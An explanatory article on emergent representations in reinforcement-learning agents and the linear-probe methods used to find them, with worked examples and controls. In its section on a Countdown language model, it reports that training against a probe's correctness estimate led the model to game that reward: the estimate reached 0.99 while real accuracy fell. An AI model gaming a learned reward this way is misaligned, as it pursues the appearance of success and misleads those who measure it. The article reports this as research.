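# Emergent Representations in Reinforcement-Learning Agents

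## Reinforcement learning, network activations and linear probes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Reward is a number the agent receives after each action. Nobody shows the agent the correct action or tells it what the things around it are. Even so, the agent's neural network sometimes learns to encode facts about the agent's surroundings without labels, extra training targets or built-in modules for those facts. A fact encoded in this way is called an emergent representation.

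In *Inducing Functions through Reinforcement Learning without Task Specification*, Cho, Lee and Yoon (2021) trained an agent on a small survival game that showed it a picture of a handwritten digit at every step. The digit stood for a predator, prey, rotten food or nothing, and the agent could run, eat or stay. It earned 1 point for each step it stayed alive, and nothing in the training named the four kinds. The researchers then fitted a simple classifier to the output of the agent's image-processing network, and it sorted unfamiliar pictures into the four kinds with about 93.6% accuracy.

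### States, actions and values

At any moment the environment is in some state s, such as the positions of all the pieces on a board. The agent picks an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a) and returns a reward r. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, π. If the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, and the agent fully observes the state, the problem is a Markov decision process.

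The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) illustrates its effect with γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 is then worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so even a mild discount makes the shorter route more valuable.

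The value function V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows a given policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a first and follows the policy after that. An agent that has the Q-values of the best policy needs nothing else in order to act well, since it can take whichever action has the highest one. Those Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

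Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

Here R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, the sum runs over possible next states, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in each. The value of an action is therefore its expected immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the best next action. The equation replaces a sum over all future rewards with a single step of lookahead.

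Murphy's worked example is a corridor of three cells. The goal is to the right of cell 3, and a dead end is to the left of cell 1. Reaching either ends the episode, but only reaching the goal gives a reward, which is 1. With γ = 0.9, stepping right from cell 3 is worth 1. Stepping right from cell 2 gives no immediate reward but leads to a cell worth 1, so it is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Stepping right from cell 1 is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Steps to the left follow the same rule, so going from cell 3 back to cell 2 is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

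| Cell | Q-value of left | Q-value of right | Value of the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.729 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 1 | 1 |

At γ = 0, every entry is zero except the one for the last step into the goal, so an agent in cell 1 has no basis for choosing an action. At γ = 1, both directions from cell 2 are worth 1 because the agent can always turn round later, so it can no longer use the values to choose a direction.

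A real agent does not know p(s′ | s, a), so it cannot solve the equation on paper. Q-learning, a standard method, starts from arbitrary guesses and corrects them after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The number η sets the size of the correction. Suppose every guess starts at 0, η is 0.5, and the agent repeatedly walks right from cell 1 to the goal. After one episode, only the guess for the last step has changed, to 0.5. After two, the guess for the step out of cell 2 is 0.225. The guess for the step out of cell 1 first changes in the third episode, to about 0.10. The effect of the reward spreads backwards through the corridor in this way. The agent never has to predict where a step will lead, because the method uses s′ only once the agent has arrived there.

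Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the policy directly, and actor-critic methods train a policy together with a value estimate. A table can hold six Q-values, but a video game has too many possible screens for a table, so a neural network computes the Q-values or the policy from what the agent observes. Training then changes the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes.

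### Partial observability and memory

Often the agent does not observe the full state. A robot in a building may face a door that looks like a dozen others, though each requires a different action. A hidden variable is a quantity in the environment that the agent does not observe.

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) uses a simple task in which a string of 0s and 1s appears one symbol at a time. The agent chooses about half of the symbols, and the others are random. At the end, the agent receives a reward of 1 if the number of 1s is even. The latest symbol does not reveal whether the count so far is odd or even, but the agent can track this by remembering one bit and flipping it at every 1.

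In that task, the past determines the hidden variable exactly. More often, the past only narrows it down, and the ideal summary is a belief, which is the probability of each possible state given everything observed so far. The best policy needs no other information about the past. Computing a belief exactly requires knowing how the environment works, and even then it takes too much computation to be practical in most sizable problems.

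Engineers therefore settle for less. One option is to feed the network the last few observations together, which loses anything older. Another is a recurrent network, which carries a set of numbers from each time step to the next. In the notation of *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025), the update is

m_t = μ(o_t, a_t, m_{t−1})

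where o_t and a_t are the latest observation and action, and m is the memory state. (Much of the literature calls m the "hidden state", which is unfortunate, because it is the one thing a researcher can read off directly.) Usually reward training shapes μ along with the rest of the network, and no one specifies what it should retain.

Hausknecht and Stone (2015) gave an early example in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, where a recurrent agent played Atari games from one frame at a time. A single frame does not show how fast a ball is moving, but the network recovered the velocity by combining frames. Across ten games with flickering screens, however, recurrence brought no systematic improvement. In the simulated dosing task of *Recurrent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chemotherapy Control under Partial Observability* (2026), agents with and without memory performed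 about equally well when they observed the patient's full state, but the recurrent agents did far better when observations were incomplete and noisy.

A recurrent network may not need training to be useful. *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* (2026) kept the recurrent part fixed and trained only the module that reads it. The agents could still recall information over hundreds of steps and performed competitively on a range of control tasks. This complicates the search for emergent representations, because finding information about the past in an agent's memory state does not prove that the agent learned to store it through reward.

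### Model-free and model-based agents

A model-based agent has a component that predicts what follows from taking a given action in a given state, including the reward. MuZero, for example, searches through possible futures inside a learned model before it acts. Model-free agents have no such component. They include the Q-learner in the corridor and any agent whose training adjusts only its policy.

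The distinction between model-based and model-free agents concerns what engineers built and what they trained it to do. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, point out that the designers of a model-based system supply the model or the module that learns it, so they know where it is. The designers of a model-free agent supply neither, but training may still have produced something like a model inside the network.

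The corridor example makes this plausible. The Q-value of going left from cell 2 is 0.729. Dividing this by 0.9 gives 0.81, which is the value of cell 1 and of no other cell, so we can work out where that step leads from a table that contains only expected rewards. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) describes the main limit of this method. In a maze with a single goal and no randomness, the best attainable value of a place depends only on its distance from the goal. If two places are equally far away, we cannot determine from the Q-values which of them an action leads to. Reward for one goal can therefore leave the environment's workings partly undetermined, and researchers have to look inside a particular network to find out whether it encodes more than its values require.

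### Layers and activations

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers x, forms weighted sums of them, and passes each sum through a simple function f, for example one that replaces negative numbers with zero:

h = f(Wx + c)

The entries of h are the layer's activations. The weights W and c stay fixed once training ends, while the activations change with every input. Together, a layer's activations form a vector, often called its feature vector. This vector can be short. For example, the image network in the survival game reduces each picture to four numbers. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a larger agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, on an 8 × 8 board, and each of its three recurrent layers holds 32 activations for every square.

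In work on emergent representations, a feature is a property of the input or the world that some pattern of activations tracks. The pattern can involve several units, so "predator" might correspond to one activation being high while two others are low.

The layers of a network cannot add information about an image, but they can rearrange the information it already contains. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, measured this in ResNet-50, a network that other researchers had trained on labelled photographs. A linear classifier named the wrong object 99% of the time when working from the raw pixels, and 31% of the time when working from the last of the intermediate layers they tested. The deeper layer had put the relevant information into a form that weighted sums could pick out. Accuracy improved steadily with depth in this network,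 but that does not always happen. In the Sokoban agent, Bush and colleagues found little difference between layers for the features they studied.

### The linear probe

The classifier in that experiment is a linear probe, the main tool in this field. To use one, researchers first train the agent as usual and freeze its weights. They then run the agent and record, at each step, the activations h and the true value of the property they care about, which the simulator can supply even when the agent has no access to it. Finally, they fit a linear function that predicts the property from h and test it on held-out data. Allchin splits the data by whole episodes, which matters because neighbouring steps in an episode are often nearly identical.

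For a property with several classes, the probe computes one score per class:

score_k = w_k · h + b_k

The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The probe predicts the class with the highest score. Suppose a layer has two activations, h = (2, 0.5), and the probe has learned the weights (1, −1) for "predator" and (−1, 1) for "prey", with both constants b_k at zero. The scores are 1.5 and −1.5, so the probe predicts "predator". If the property is a quantity, such as hunger, a single weighted sum w · h + b gives the estimate directly. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) applies this kind of probe to robot-control models to look for activations that behave like a value estimate.

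Fitting a probe changes only the probe's own weights. Neural networks learn from gradients, which indicate whether to raise or lower each weight to reduce an error, and no gradient flows from the probe back into the agent. Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers, which take readings at many places without affecting what they measure.

Probes are kept linear because a powerful classifier could compute the property itself from other information in the activations, and its success would then not show that the network had computed it. A weighted sum has much less capacity to do this. The probes that read a single Sokoban square have just 160 weights, 32 for each of five classes. A network's own layers also begin with weighted sums, so the next layer can easily use whatever a linear probe can read from the current one.

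Three scores recur in the experiments:

- Accuracy is the share of held-back examples that the probe classifies correctly.
- R² is 1 minus the probe's squared error divided by the squared error of always guessing the average; 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than that guess.
- Macro F1 is the plain average, over all classes, of each class's F1, a number between 0 and 1 that is high only if the probe finds most members of the class and raises few false alarms.

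Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, and it is useful when some classes are much more common than others. In Sokoban, a probe can predict which way the agent will next push a box off each square. The agent will never again push a box off most squares, so "never" is by far the most common answer. If "never" were correct for 90% of squares, a probe that always gave that answer would be 90% accurate without using any information from the network. Its F1 would be about 0.95 for "never" and zero for each of the four directions, so its macro F1 would be about 0.19. Allchin instead counts only the accuracy a probe gains over always naming the most common class.

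Even when a probe scores highly, the information it finds may play no part in what the network does, because the two are trained separately and for different purposes. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) identifies this as a main limitation of the method. For example, a probe could detect an agent's hunger from its activations even if the agent never uses that information to choose its actions. To test whether the agent uses a feature, researchers alter the activations and observe its behaviour. Allchin shifts them along the direction that the probe associates with a different hidden state, checks whether the agent's choice changes as that state would require, and compares the effect with that of a random shift of the same size.

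## What it means that a feature was never trained for

Researchers who report that an agent learned a feature without training for it may mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that the feature was unlabelled, meaning nobody gave the network correct values of it to learn from. A stronger claim is that it was also untargeted, meaning the designers added neither an auxiliary objective (an extra training target besides reward) nor a built-in module for it. The strongest is that an agent without the feature could have earned just as much reward.

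Training can encourage a network to encode a feature without providing labels for it. In one of Allchin's experiments, the agent that tracks odd and even counts also had to predict the true state at every step, so the feature was both labelled and targeted. Agents in another experiment saw an extra stream of symbols that sometimes revealed the state, and they had to predict each symbol before seeing it. Those networks were never given the state as a label, but having to predict the symbols still encouraged them to encode it.

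Navigation offers a similar contrast. *Teaching Agents how to Map* (2021) added mapping objectives to the training of a recurrent agent that had to find several objects, and its success rate rose from 16.7% to 43.0%. If a probe found a map in that agent's memory, the map would be a trained one, even though nothing in the architecture resembles a map. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) used no mapping objectives or map labels. Its agents could sense only their own movement, their networks consisted of general-purpose layers, and reward alone trained them to reach a point at a given distance and direction. They succeeded about 95% of the time in unfamiliar environments, and maps emerged in their memory. These maps were "selective and task dependent", as one would expect if the reward influenced what the agents stored.

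In most reported cases, as in this one, the first two claims hold and the third fails, because the feature helps the agent earn its reward. This is hardly a defect, since nothing in training favors features that don't affect reward. But it does mean the findings are surprising for a different reason, which is that such a sparse signal was enough to produce the feature.

### When reward requires a feature

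Two situations may differ in some feature, such as whether the animal in view is a predator or prey. If the same action is best in both, an agent can treat them alike and lose nothing. But an agent that always takes the best action must have different activations in the two situations if their best actions differ, because it computes its action from its activations. A network that estimates Q-values has to make somewhat finer distinctions, since it also estimates the value of the inferior actions.

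This argument shows only that the activations differ somehow. It would take experiments to show whether a linear probe could find the feature, and whether the network encodes the feature itself and not just the action that goes with it.

It also matters how the designers compute the reward, because a reward can do the work of labels. Allchin tried giving agents a bonus at every step:

F = γΦ(q′) − Φ(q)

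Here q is the true state before the step, q′ is the true state after it, and Φ is the best achievable chance of success from a given state. The agents received no labels and had no auxiliary objective, but the bonus depended on the state they were supposed to discover. On the odd-or-even task, a probe then beat the most-common-answer baseline by 30 percentage points, compared with 28 for a network trained directly on the true state. The reward can therefore supply nearly the same information as labels, even when a feature has none.

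### The survival agent

The reward in Cho and colleagues' survival game carries much less information about what the agent is facing, because every step survived earns the same point. Pictures from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, represent four classes, such as predator or prey. Each class consists of two different digits, so its pictures do not all look alike. The agent's survival also depends on two hidden variables, hunger and sickness.

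The network has three parts. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image and outputs four numbers. A recurrent network keeps running estimates of hunger and sickness. A third network combines their outputs to compute a Q-value for each of the three actions. The researchers compared this agent with B1, a baseline that receives the true hunger and sickness values, and B2, a baseline that has no access to them.

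The agent survived for about 40 steps on average, and B2 for fewer than 20, so keeping track of the hidden variables evidently helped the agent survive. The linear probe's accuracy was 93.6% for the agent's pictures, 95.3% for B1 and 75.6% for B2. The recurrent network's estimates correlated with true hunger at 0.977 and with true sickness at 0.945. In a later version of the paper, Cho and colleagues conclude that such functions can arise "without any pre-training or specifying them".

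It is largely right to say that the agent was never trained to represent the class of the picture. Its training involved neither class labels nor an auxiliary objective for the classes. The size of the image vector is the one design choice that may have helped, because it has four numbers for four classes and the network can devote one number to each. The small vector also forced the network to discard almost all the other information in a picture of several hundred pixels, but nobody specified that it should keep the class.

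The reward did require the class, however. An agent that treated predators like prey would not last long.

A related worry is that the probe might simply be detecting the agent's choice of action. Cho and colleagues reply that the best response to a picture also depends on hunger and sickness, so one class can call for different actions at different times. This answers the worry well, but it does not show that the agent could have done without the class. If anything, it shows that the agent needed it. The image network never receives information about hunger or sickness, so it cannot work out the best action by itself and has to pass on something that will be useful whatever condition the agent is in.

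Suppose, to simplify, that prey is worth eating only when the agent is hungry. If the image network passed on "eat", a well-fed agent would take the wrong action. Passing on "prey" would let the next network choose the right action whether or not the agent is hungry. More generally, the image network needs to distinguish two classes if they call for different actions under at least one combination of hunger and sickness.

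The same reasoning may explain B2's lower score. An agent that acts on the picture alone has one best action for each class. With three actions and four classes, at least two classes must share an action, and the image network could merge them without changing the agent's behaviour. If all four classes were equally common, a probe that identified two perfectly and guessed between the other two would be right 75% of the time, close to B2's 75.6%. This may well be a coincidence, because B2 also estimates Q-values, which can differ between two classes that share a best action. B2 also dies sooner, so it learns from different experience. Even so, B2 is probably the best evidence in the paper that reward shaped the image network. It learned from the same kind of pictures as the main agent but lacked the information that made all the distinctions useful, and it separated the classes less well.

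The paper reports no results for an untrained network. Such a network would still preserve some information about its input, and the probe may separate some of the classes itself. Suppose the eight digits in the game formed eight tight clusters, scattered at random in the four-dimensional space of the image vector. Eight clusters can be divided into two groups in 256 ways, and by a standard counting theorem a linear boundary can produce 198 of them. A linear probe could therefore often put two unrelated digits into the same class even if the agent had not learned to group them. An untrained network is unlikely to form such tight clusters, but without testing one, it is unclear how much of the 93.6% is due to training.

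### Hunger and sickness

The results for hunger and sickness look even better, with correlations close to 1, but the design helped the network more here. At the first step of each game, the network receives the true values through the same two inputs that later carry its own estimates. The part that computes Q-values therefore has to treat one input as hunger and the other as sickness from the start. The simplest solution for the recurrent network is to keep using those inputs in the same way and in the same units.

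The designers fixed the location and scale of the two features. The agent still had to learn from reward how to update them, such as how much to add to hunger after each step and how much to subtract after a meal. But calling the features "unlabelled" is generous, because the agent starts every game with their correct values, and two inputs reserved for two hidden variables are close to a built-in module.

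Hunger is also easy to track. It depends mostly on the number of steps since the agent last ate, so a simple counter that resets at each meal would match it closely. Whether to call such a counter an estimate of hunger is partly a matter of definition, since hunger in this game is little more than that count. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to find moments when their values differ and check which one the activations match.

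A cruder possibility is that the network just counts steps from the beginning of the game. The reported correlation of 0.977 with hunger helps to exclude this. If a game consists of n equal stretches, with hunger rising steadily from zero in each, the correlation between hunger and elapsed time is 1/n, so a single meal halfway through would reduce it to 0.5. Sickness is presumably a better test than hunger, because it should depend more on what the agent has done and less on elapsed time. Its correlation was slightly lower, but still high.

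### Crediting the reward

One way to check whether training produced a feature is to probe an untrained network, because anything the probe finds there must come from the input, the architecture or the probe itself. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019) included an untrained convolutional network among its baselines. The study also probed agents that had learned Atari games from reward over 50 million frames, and their features did poorly against the baselines. The paper describes this result as preliminary.

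Bush and colleagues obtained a much clearer result in 2025 by repeatedly probing their Sokoban agent during training for two features, where the agent will move next and where the boxes will move next. Because the architecture stayed the same, any growth in these features must have come from training. Probe scores for both rose mainly early in the first 50 million steps and were somewhat higher still in the fully trained agent.

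The researchers trained new probes at each stage because these features depend on the agent's own behaviour, which changes as it learns. This change also makes it harder to compare scores across stages. A skilled agent's next moves may be easier to predict than a beginner's, so the score could rise even if the network represents those moves no better.

Even then, it does not follow that the content of the reward is responsible. Training can change a network in many ways, some of which have little to do with what the reward is for. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) isolates this effect in language models by handing out rewards at random. It measures the average change in performance:

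Δ = E[J(model after training on random rewards)] − J(starting model)

J is the model's performance on the task, and E is the average over repeated runs. Any improvement under random rewards does not come from feedback about which answers were correct. The study measures performance, not internal features, but researchers could run the same test with a probe score in place of J. If random rewards raised the probe score as much as real ones, the feature would not result from what the reward measured.

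### A language model that encodes whether its answer is correct

The survival agent started from scratch, so its features could not have come from pretraining. Language models are harder to judge because they first learn to predict text from a vast collection of documents. They already encode a great deal before any training on reward begins.

A Stanford student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), illustrates the difficulty. The students studied a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on Countdown, a puzzle in which three or four numbers must be combined arithmetically to reach a target. For example, 20, 14 and 40 can make 28, since 40 × 14 / 20 = 28. The model had already learned from written examples of Countdown reasoning. The students then gave it 100 steps of reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for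 a wrong answer in a readable format, and 0 for no readable answer. Its first-attempt success rate on a 50-problem test rose from 28.6% to 53.5%.

They recorded the model's activations at the end of its written reasoning, just before it gave its answer, and trained a linear probe to predict whether the answer would be correct. They measured the result by AUROC, which is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen correct attempt a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfection gives 1. The probe scored 0.912 before reinforcement learning and 0.982 afterwards. Slightly different figures appear in a comparison of several positions in the text:

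| Where the probe took its activations | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| End of the reasoning | 0.904 | 0.980 |
| Confident phrases, such as "this works" | 0.887 | 0.852 |
| Random positions in the reasoning | 0.562 | 0.562 |

The reward in this experiment is practically a label for the feature, since it shows whether the answer was correct. But the training method doesn't require the model to predict the reward. It compares each attempt's reward with the average for other attempts at the same problem and makes the better attempts more likely. An actor-critic method would differ because it trains a value estimate to predict this kind of outcome.

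How much of the feature is due to reward depends partly on the measure used. The probe scored 0.412 above chance before reinforcement learning and 0.482 afterwards, so by that measure about 85% of the feature was already there. But the proportion of pairs that the probe ranked wrongly fell from 8.8% to 1.8%, so reinforcement learning also removed about four fifths of the errors. Both descriptions are accurate, but quoting only one would be misleading.

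The model also seems to have kept much the same feature throughout, since a probe trained on the earlier model scored 0.953 on the later one without adjustment. Reinforcement learning had therefore not built a new representation of correctness somewhere else. The old probe detected about 0.04 of the total gain of 0.07, and only a new probe detected the rest.

Even that gain may not come entirely from better representations. The students tested each model on its own attempts, and the later model's successes and failures may have been easier to tell apart. Comparing attempts at the same problem removes some of this effect, and in that comparison the average score rose less, from 0.882 to 0.927. A cleaner test would have both models process the same written attempts.

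It is also doubtful whether the probe detects correctness itself. In a further experiment, Yeung and Ramaswamy used the probe's estimate as the reward instead of the real result. The estimate rose from 0.47 to 0.99, while actual accuracy fell from about 30% to 17%. The model had learned to write in an orderly, step-by-step style that often accompanied correct answers in the probe's training data. Some of the original 0.982 may therefore reflect style, which reinforcement learning also changes.

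The students found no sign that the model used the probe's direction to solve the puzzles. Shifting the activations along it had about the same effect on accuracy as shifting them in a random direction. They report that the direction became partly causal after they used the probe as a reward, because at one strength the shift gave an accuracy 8 points higher than a random shift. This is weak evidence, since the difference is roughly 1.4 standard errors with about 100 test cases in each condition, and the random shift did better at twice the strength.

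The score of 0.912 also needs explaining. It comes from a model that had been through both pretraining and training on worked examples, and the project did not probe the original pretrained model. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, provide some of the missing evidence. They applied reinforcement learning directly to a larger pretrained model from the same family, also on Countdown. The resulting model marked each attempt in its reasoning as working or not working, and linear probes predicted the mark with over 90% accuracy in most layers. Disabling as few as three of the network's 576 attention heads (components that carry information from one part of the text to another) stopped the model from recognising its own solutions. The researchers found similar components in the pretrained model, so reinforcement learning seems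 to have used machinery that already existed.

Training on written examples can also contribute. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) mostly studied models that had learned to reason by imitating the output of DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning. The imitators received no reward for correct answers in that training, but probes could still predict whether their answers were right, and did so much better than probes of a comparable model without training in long reasoning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the imitation training strengthened the feature. The comparison is not perfectly even, because one model produced long chains of reasoning and the other short answers. Reward also played an indirect role by shaping DeepSeek-R1.

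In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model on the same data, one with reinforcement learning and the other by imitation. They then broke down the activations of the original model and both trained copies into a shared set of features. Imitation added many features found only in the trained model, while reinforcement learning added few. They explain this by saying that imitation dictates every step of the reasoning, whereas reward depends only on the final answer and so lets the model use the features it already has.

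Strengthening a small set of existing features in the original model also let it answer questions it had got wrong, including 56% of those from one science test. This evidence is limited because the original model had failed all of these questions, so even arbitrary changes to its answers would have corrected some.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed one set of features through 13 stages of training on mathematics problems. The changes were small, and most of the features that grew stronger concerned layout, such as breaks between steps. Adding those features to the original model raised its score from 5% to 19%, about the same as reinforcement learning had achieved. The score counted only correct answers in the required format, and much of the improvement came from the format. They also examined 29 problems that another model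 solved only after reinforcement learning. Given up to 64 attempts, that model could solve all of them before the training.

But the features they tracked explained less than half of the variation in the activations, so their method may have missed some new features that arose in the rest.

For the Countdown model, the most likely explanation is that pretraining and worked examples supplied most of the correctness feature, and reward made it more reliable. This explanation applies to a short period of training. When Du and colleagues continued training for another 2,000 steps, the proportion of correct answers in any format rose from 30% to 41%, so the improvement was no longer only in layout. Yeung and Ramaswamy stopped after 100 steps, so their result doesn't show how much more of the feature would be due to reward after longer training.

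## What a successful probe does and does not show

A probe's success at predicting some property X from an agent's activations does not by itself show that the agent represents X or that it uses X to choose its actions. Both conclusions depend on further premises that can be false even when the probe's score is high, and researchers have a control for each premise.

| Premise | How it can fail | Control |
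|---|---|---|
| The probe does better than guessing | One value of X is very common | Compare with always naming that value; use balanced scores |
| The network has made X easier to read | X is just as easy to read from the observation | Train the same probe on the raw input |
| Training is responsible | Random weights preserve enough information | Probe an untrained network |
| The probe finds X and does not compute it | The probe is powerful enough to learn the task itself | Random-label tasks; small or linear probes |
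| The probe finds X and not something that accompanies it | The agent's action, the time or a nearby object predicts X | New environments, altered inputs, data from other behaviour |
| The agent uses X | The information has no effect on its choices | Change the activations and watch the behaviour |

### Guessing and the raw input

To allow for unbalanced classes, Allchin rescales a probe's accuracy:

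recovery = (accuracy − m) / (1 − m)

Here m is the accuracy of always guessing the most common value. A probe with 97% accuracy has a recovery of 0.95 if m is 40%, but only 0.4 if m is 95%.

Another remedy is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the probe's accuracy on each class. With five classes, a probe that always gives the same answer scores 20%. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) studied how sequence models keep count of open brackets. In one test on Python code, where deep nesting is rare, overall and balanced accuracy differed by up to 0.55. Bush and colleagues report a separate score for each class in their Sokoban results, alongside the baseline's score.

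Doing better than guessing is a weak test of a probe. Suppose an agent must fetch a key and then open a door, and a probe predicts from its activations which one the agent will go to next. The test data are 50 episodes of 200 steps each, or 10,000 steps. Always guessing the more common answer is right 60% of the time, and the probe is right 97%.

The same kind of probe, trained on the raw observation, is right 95% of the time, because the observation lists what the agent is carrying and an agent without the key nearly always goes to the key. The first probe beat guessing by 37 points, and 35 of those were available without any network. The other 2 points amount to 200 steps, which a single unusual episode could account for. The 2-point gap would be about seven standard errors if all 10,000 steps were independent, but steps in the same episode resemble each other. If each episode effectively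 counts as one data point, the gap is about half a standard error.

The 97% therefore shows that the activations still contain information that was already easy to read from the observation. It is no evidence that the network computed where the agent was going. If the raw-input probe had scored 62%, the same 97% would have been good evidence of that.

An exploratory project trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to play Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. It had about 5 million weights and learned from reward alone over a billion steps. Linear probes on its activations predicted with high accuracy the next item it would gather, the next item it would craft and the next square it would interact with. Probes on the raw observation were also highly accurate, because what the agent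 can see and what it is carrying often make the next step obvious.

The project concluded from this that the agent does not reason by linearly representing such goals. The comparison does not quite support that conclusion, because an agent could represent a goal that is also easy to read from its observation. The comparison just provides no evidence that it does.

The claim determines how strong the input baseline should be. To show that a network has made X easier to read, a probe on the network only has to beat a linear probe on the input. If X is a hidden variable, the latest observation is too weak a baseline, because the last few observations together may reveal X. A fairer comparison gives the baseline probe a stretch of the agent's history. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a language model saw test questions during training, requires a tougher comparison,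 with the strongest classifier researchers can build from surface differences between the two sets of examples.

### Untrained networks

*Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* shows how much a probe can recover from a network with random weights. The researchers probed for values stored in the memory of 22 games, such as character positions and the number of lives left. Always guessing the most common value gave an average F1 of 0.14. Probes on an untrained convolutional network reached 0.44, and a network trained directly on the correct values reached 0.82. Probes on random weights therefore closed more than two fifths of the gap between guessing and full supervision.

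The average conceals large differences between the quantities:

| Quantity | Guessing | Untrained network | Trained on the correct values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small objects, such as balls and missiles | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.66 |
| Position of the player's character | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| Scores, clocks and lives | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.91 |

A probe F1 of 0.5 would be good evidence that training had taught a network to locate a ball, but for a clock, it would be lower than the score from an untrained network. The control therefore has to use the same property as the claim, as well as the same architecture.

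Recurrent agents need the same control. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* includes a probe of an untrained memory for comparison.

### What the probe can learn by itself

Even if a probe passes these tests, it may have computed part of the answer itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this risk. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. They then created a second task by randomly assigning each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, so "dog" might be labeled a preposition everywhere it appeared.

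Hewitt and Liang's control task gives each word a random tag. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 intermediate units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
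| Nonlinear, 10 intermediate units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes perform almost equally well on the real task. But the largest one could memorise arbitrary tags almost as well as it could predict real ones, so we can infer little about ELMo from its 97.3% accuracy. Reducing that probe from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its accuracy by only a tenth of a point and made it far more selective. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal, so using a linear probe reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

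Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be more accurate on the first layer because they can identify individual words more easily there.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task can be too unlike the real one. For example, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task comes from the probe alone. It reports that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when a random language model replaced the trained one, so the trained model's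 activations must have been helping.

A maze-playing agent illustrates the second objection. Suppose researchers assign each cell of the maze a random colour that never appears in the game, and train a probe to predict the colour of the agent's current cell. The probe has to memorise the colours, but it can do so only if the activations reveal which cell the agent is in. Activations that encode position very clearly would therefore make the control task easier and lower the probe's selectivity. This makes selectivity useful for choosing between probes on the same activations, but comparisons between layers or networks, including Hewitt and Liang's own, are harder to interpret.

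### When a linear probe fails

Simple probes can miss information. *Excess Separability* calls a failed probe weak evidence of absence, because it shows only that the property is not linearly decodable where the researchers looked. One check is to try a somewhat stronger probe. Allchin ran 153 randomly generated tasks like the odd-or-even one, and in 106 of them the linear probe achieved less than half of the possible improvement over always guessing the most common answer. A small nonlinear probe also failed in 103 of those 106, so in these agents the failures were rarely due to the probe being linear.

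Othello-GPT is a famous example of the opposite. It is a sequence model, not an agent, and was trained without reward to predict the next legal move in a game of Othello from the list of earlier moves. It never receives the board. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 grid, and a disc changes colour when the opponent traps it, so the list of moves does not directly show who owns which square.

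In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) probed the network for whether each square was black, white or empty. The best linear probe was wrong 20.4% of the time, not much better than the 26.7% on an untrained network. A small nonlinear probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time, compared with about 25% on an untrained network, so it was not simply working out the board by itself. The researchers concluded that the network encodes the board, but not in a simple linear form.

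In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the probe's labels. The network predicts moves for black and white in turn, so they labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The linear probe's accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%. Always guessing the most likely colour for each square at each point in the game gives 61.8% accuracy.

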